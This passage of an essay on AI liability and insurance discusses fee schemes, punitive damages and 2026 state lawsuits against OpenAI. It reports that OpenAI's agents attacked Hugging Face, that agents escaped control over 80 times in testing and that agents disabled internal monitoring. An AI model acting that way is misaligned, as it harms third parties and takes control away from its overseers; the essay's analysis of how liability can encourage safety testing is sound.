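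Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure that most of the experts are independent. But the method rewards experts for being honest, and they can still all be wrong. If they put the risk at 0.1%, the fee falls to $1 billion. Halving the risk then saves only $0.5 billion, so the developer no longer spends the $2 billion.

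Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, would rely on courts instead. If a smaller accident suggested that a developer had risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary ones. Weil's plan needs no yearly survey, but Trout doubts that juries could reliably estimate the connection between the accident and the risk of disaster, and fears that developers would spend more on lawyers than on safety.

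### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Private insurers would base developers' premiums on the damages they expected courts to award, but courts have so far given them very little basis for an estimate. The most important test may be California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

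The state claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. If a court accepts the nuisance claim, liability will extend to dangers that are spread too thinly for most individual lawsuits, and to models that a developer has not yet sold.

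OpenAI announced that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so nobody disputes it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of incidents and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and deceived people about them. An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

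California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named by the state would pay a total of $400,000, a trivial sum. The total would be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state's other requests are a greater threat to OpenAI. It wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

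Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm connected with ChatGPT, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. Altman could not pay for a catastrophe, but the risk of losing their own money would give executives a reason to be cautious, even at a company too small to pay for the harm it caused.

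By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot. The Canadian province of British Columbia alleges that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later committed a mass shooting at a school, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

### How to stop liability from rewarding ignorance

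Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own efforts to find problems. Besides the count of 80 incidents, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's rivals may conclude that it is safer to deliberately avoid looking for problems, since a developer that had never looked would have given the state less evidence to use.

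When liability is based on negligence, courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer would therefore want all of them to meet the industry's usual safety standard. But Trout points out that the insurer might not want any of them to exceed it, because the others would then look careless and lose more lawsuits.

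Shavell analysed two remedies that would help here. One is strict liability for a short list of catastrophes, and the other, for other harms, is to treat a failure to investigate as negligent.

Compulsory insurance adds a way to penalise developers that don't test their models, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a fault that costs $20 million to fix. The insurer charges $20 million to cover a model that has passed the test, whether or not it needed repairs first, and $40 million to cover an untested one. A developer that tests expects to pay $25 million for the test, any repairs and the premium, so testing saves it $15 million. Without the mandate, it could avoid both the test and the higher premium by going uninsured.

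A law could also set lower penalties for incidents that developers report themselves, so that they have less to fear from finding problems.
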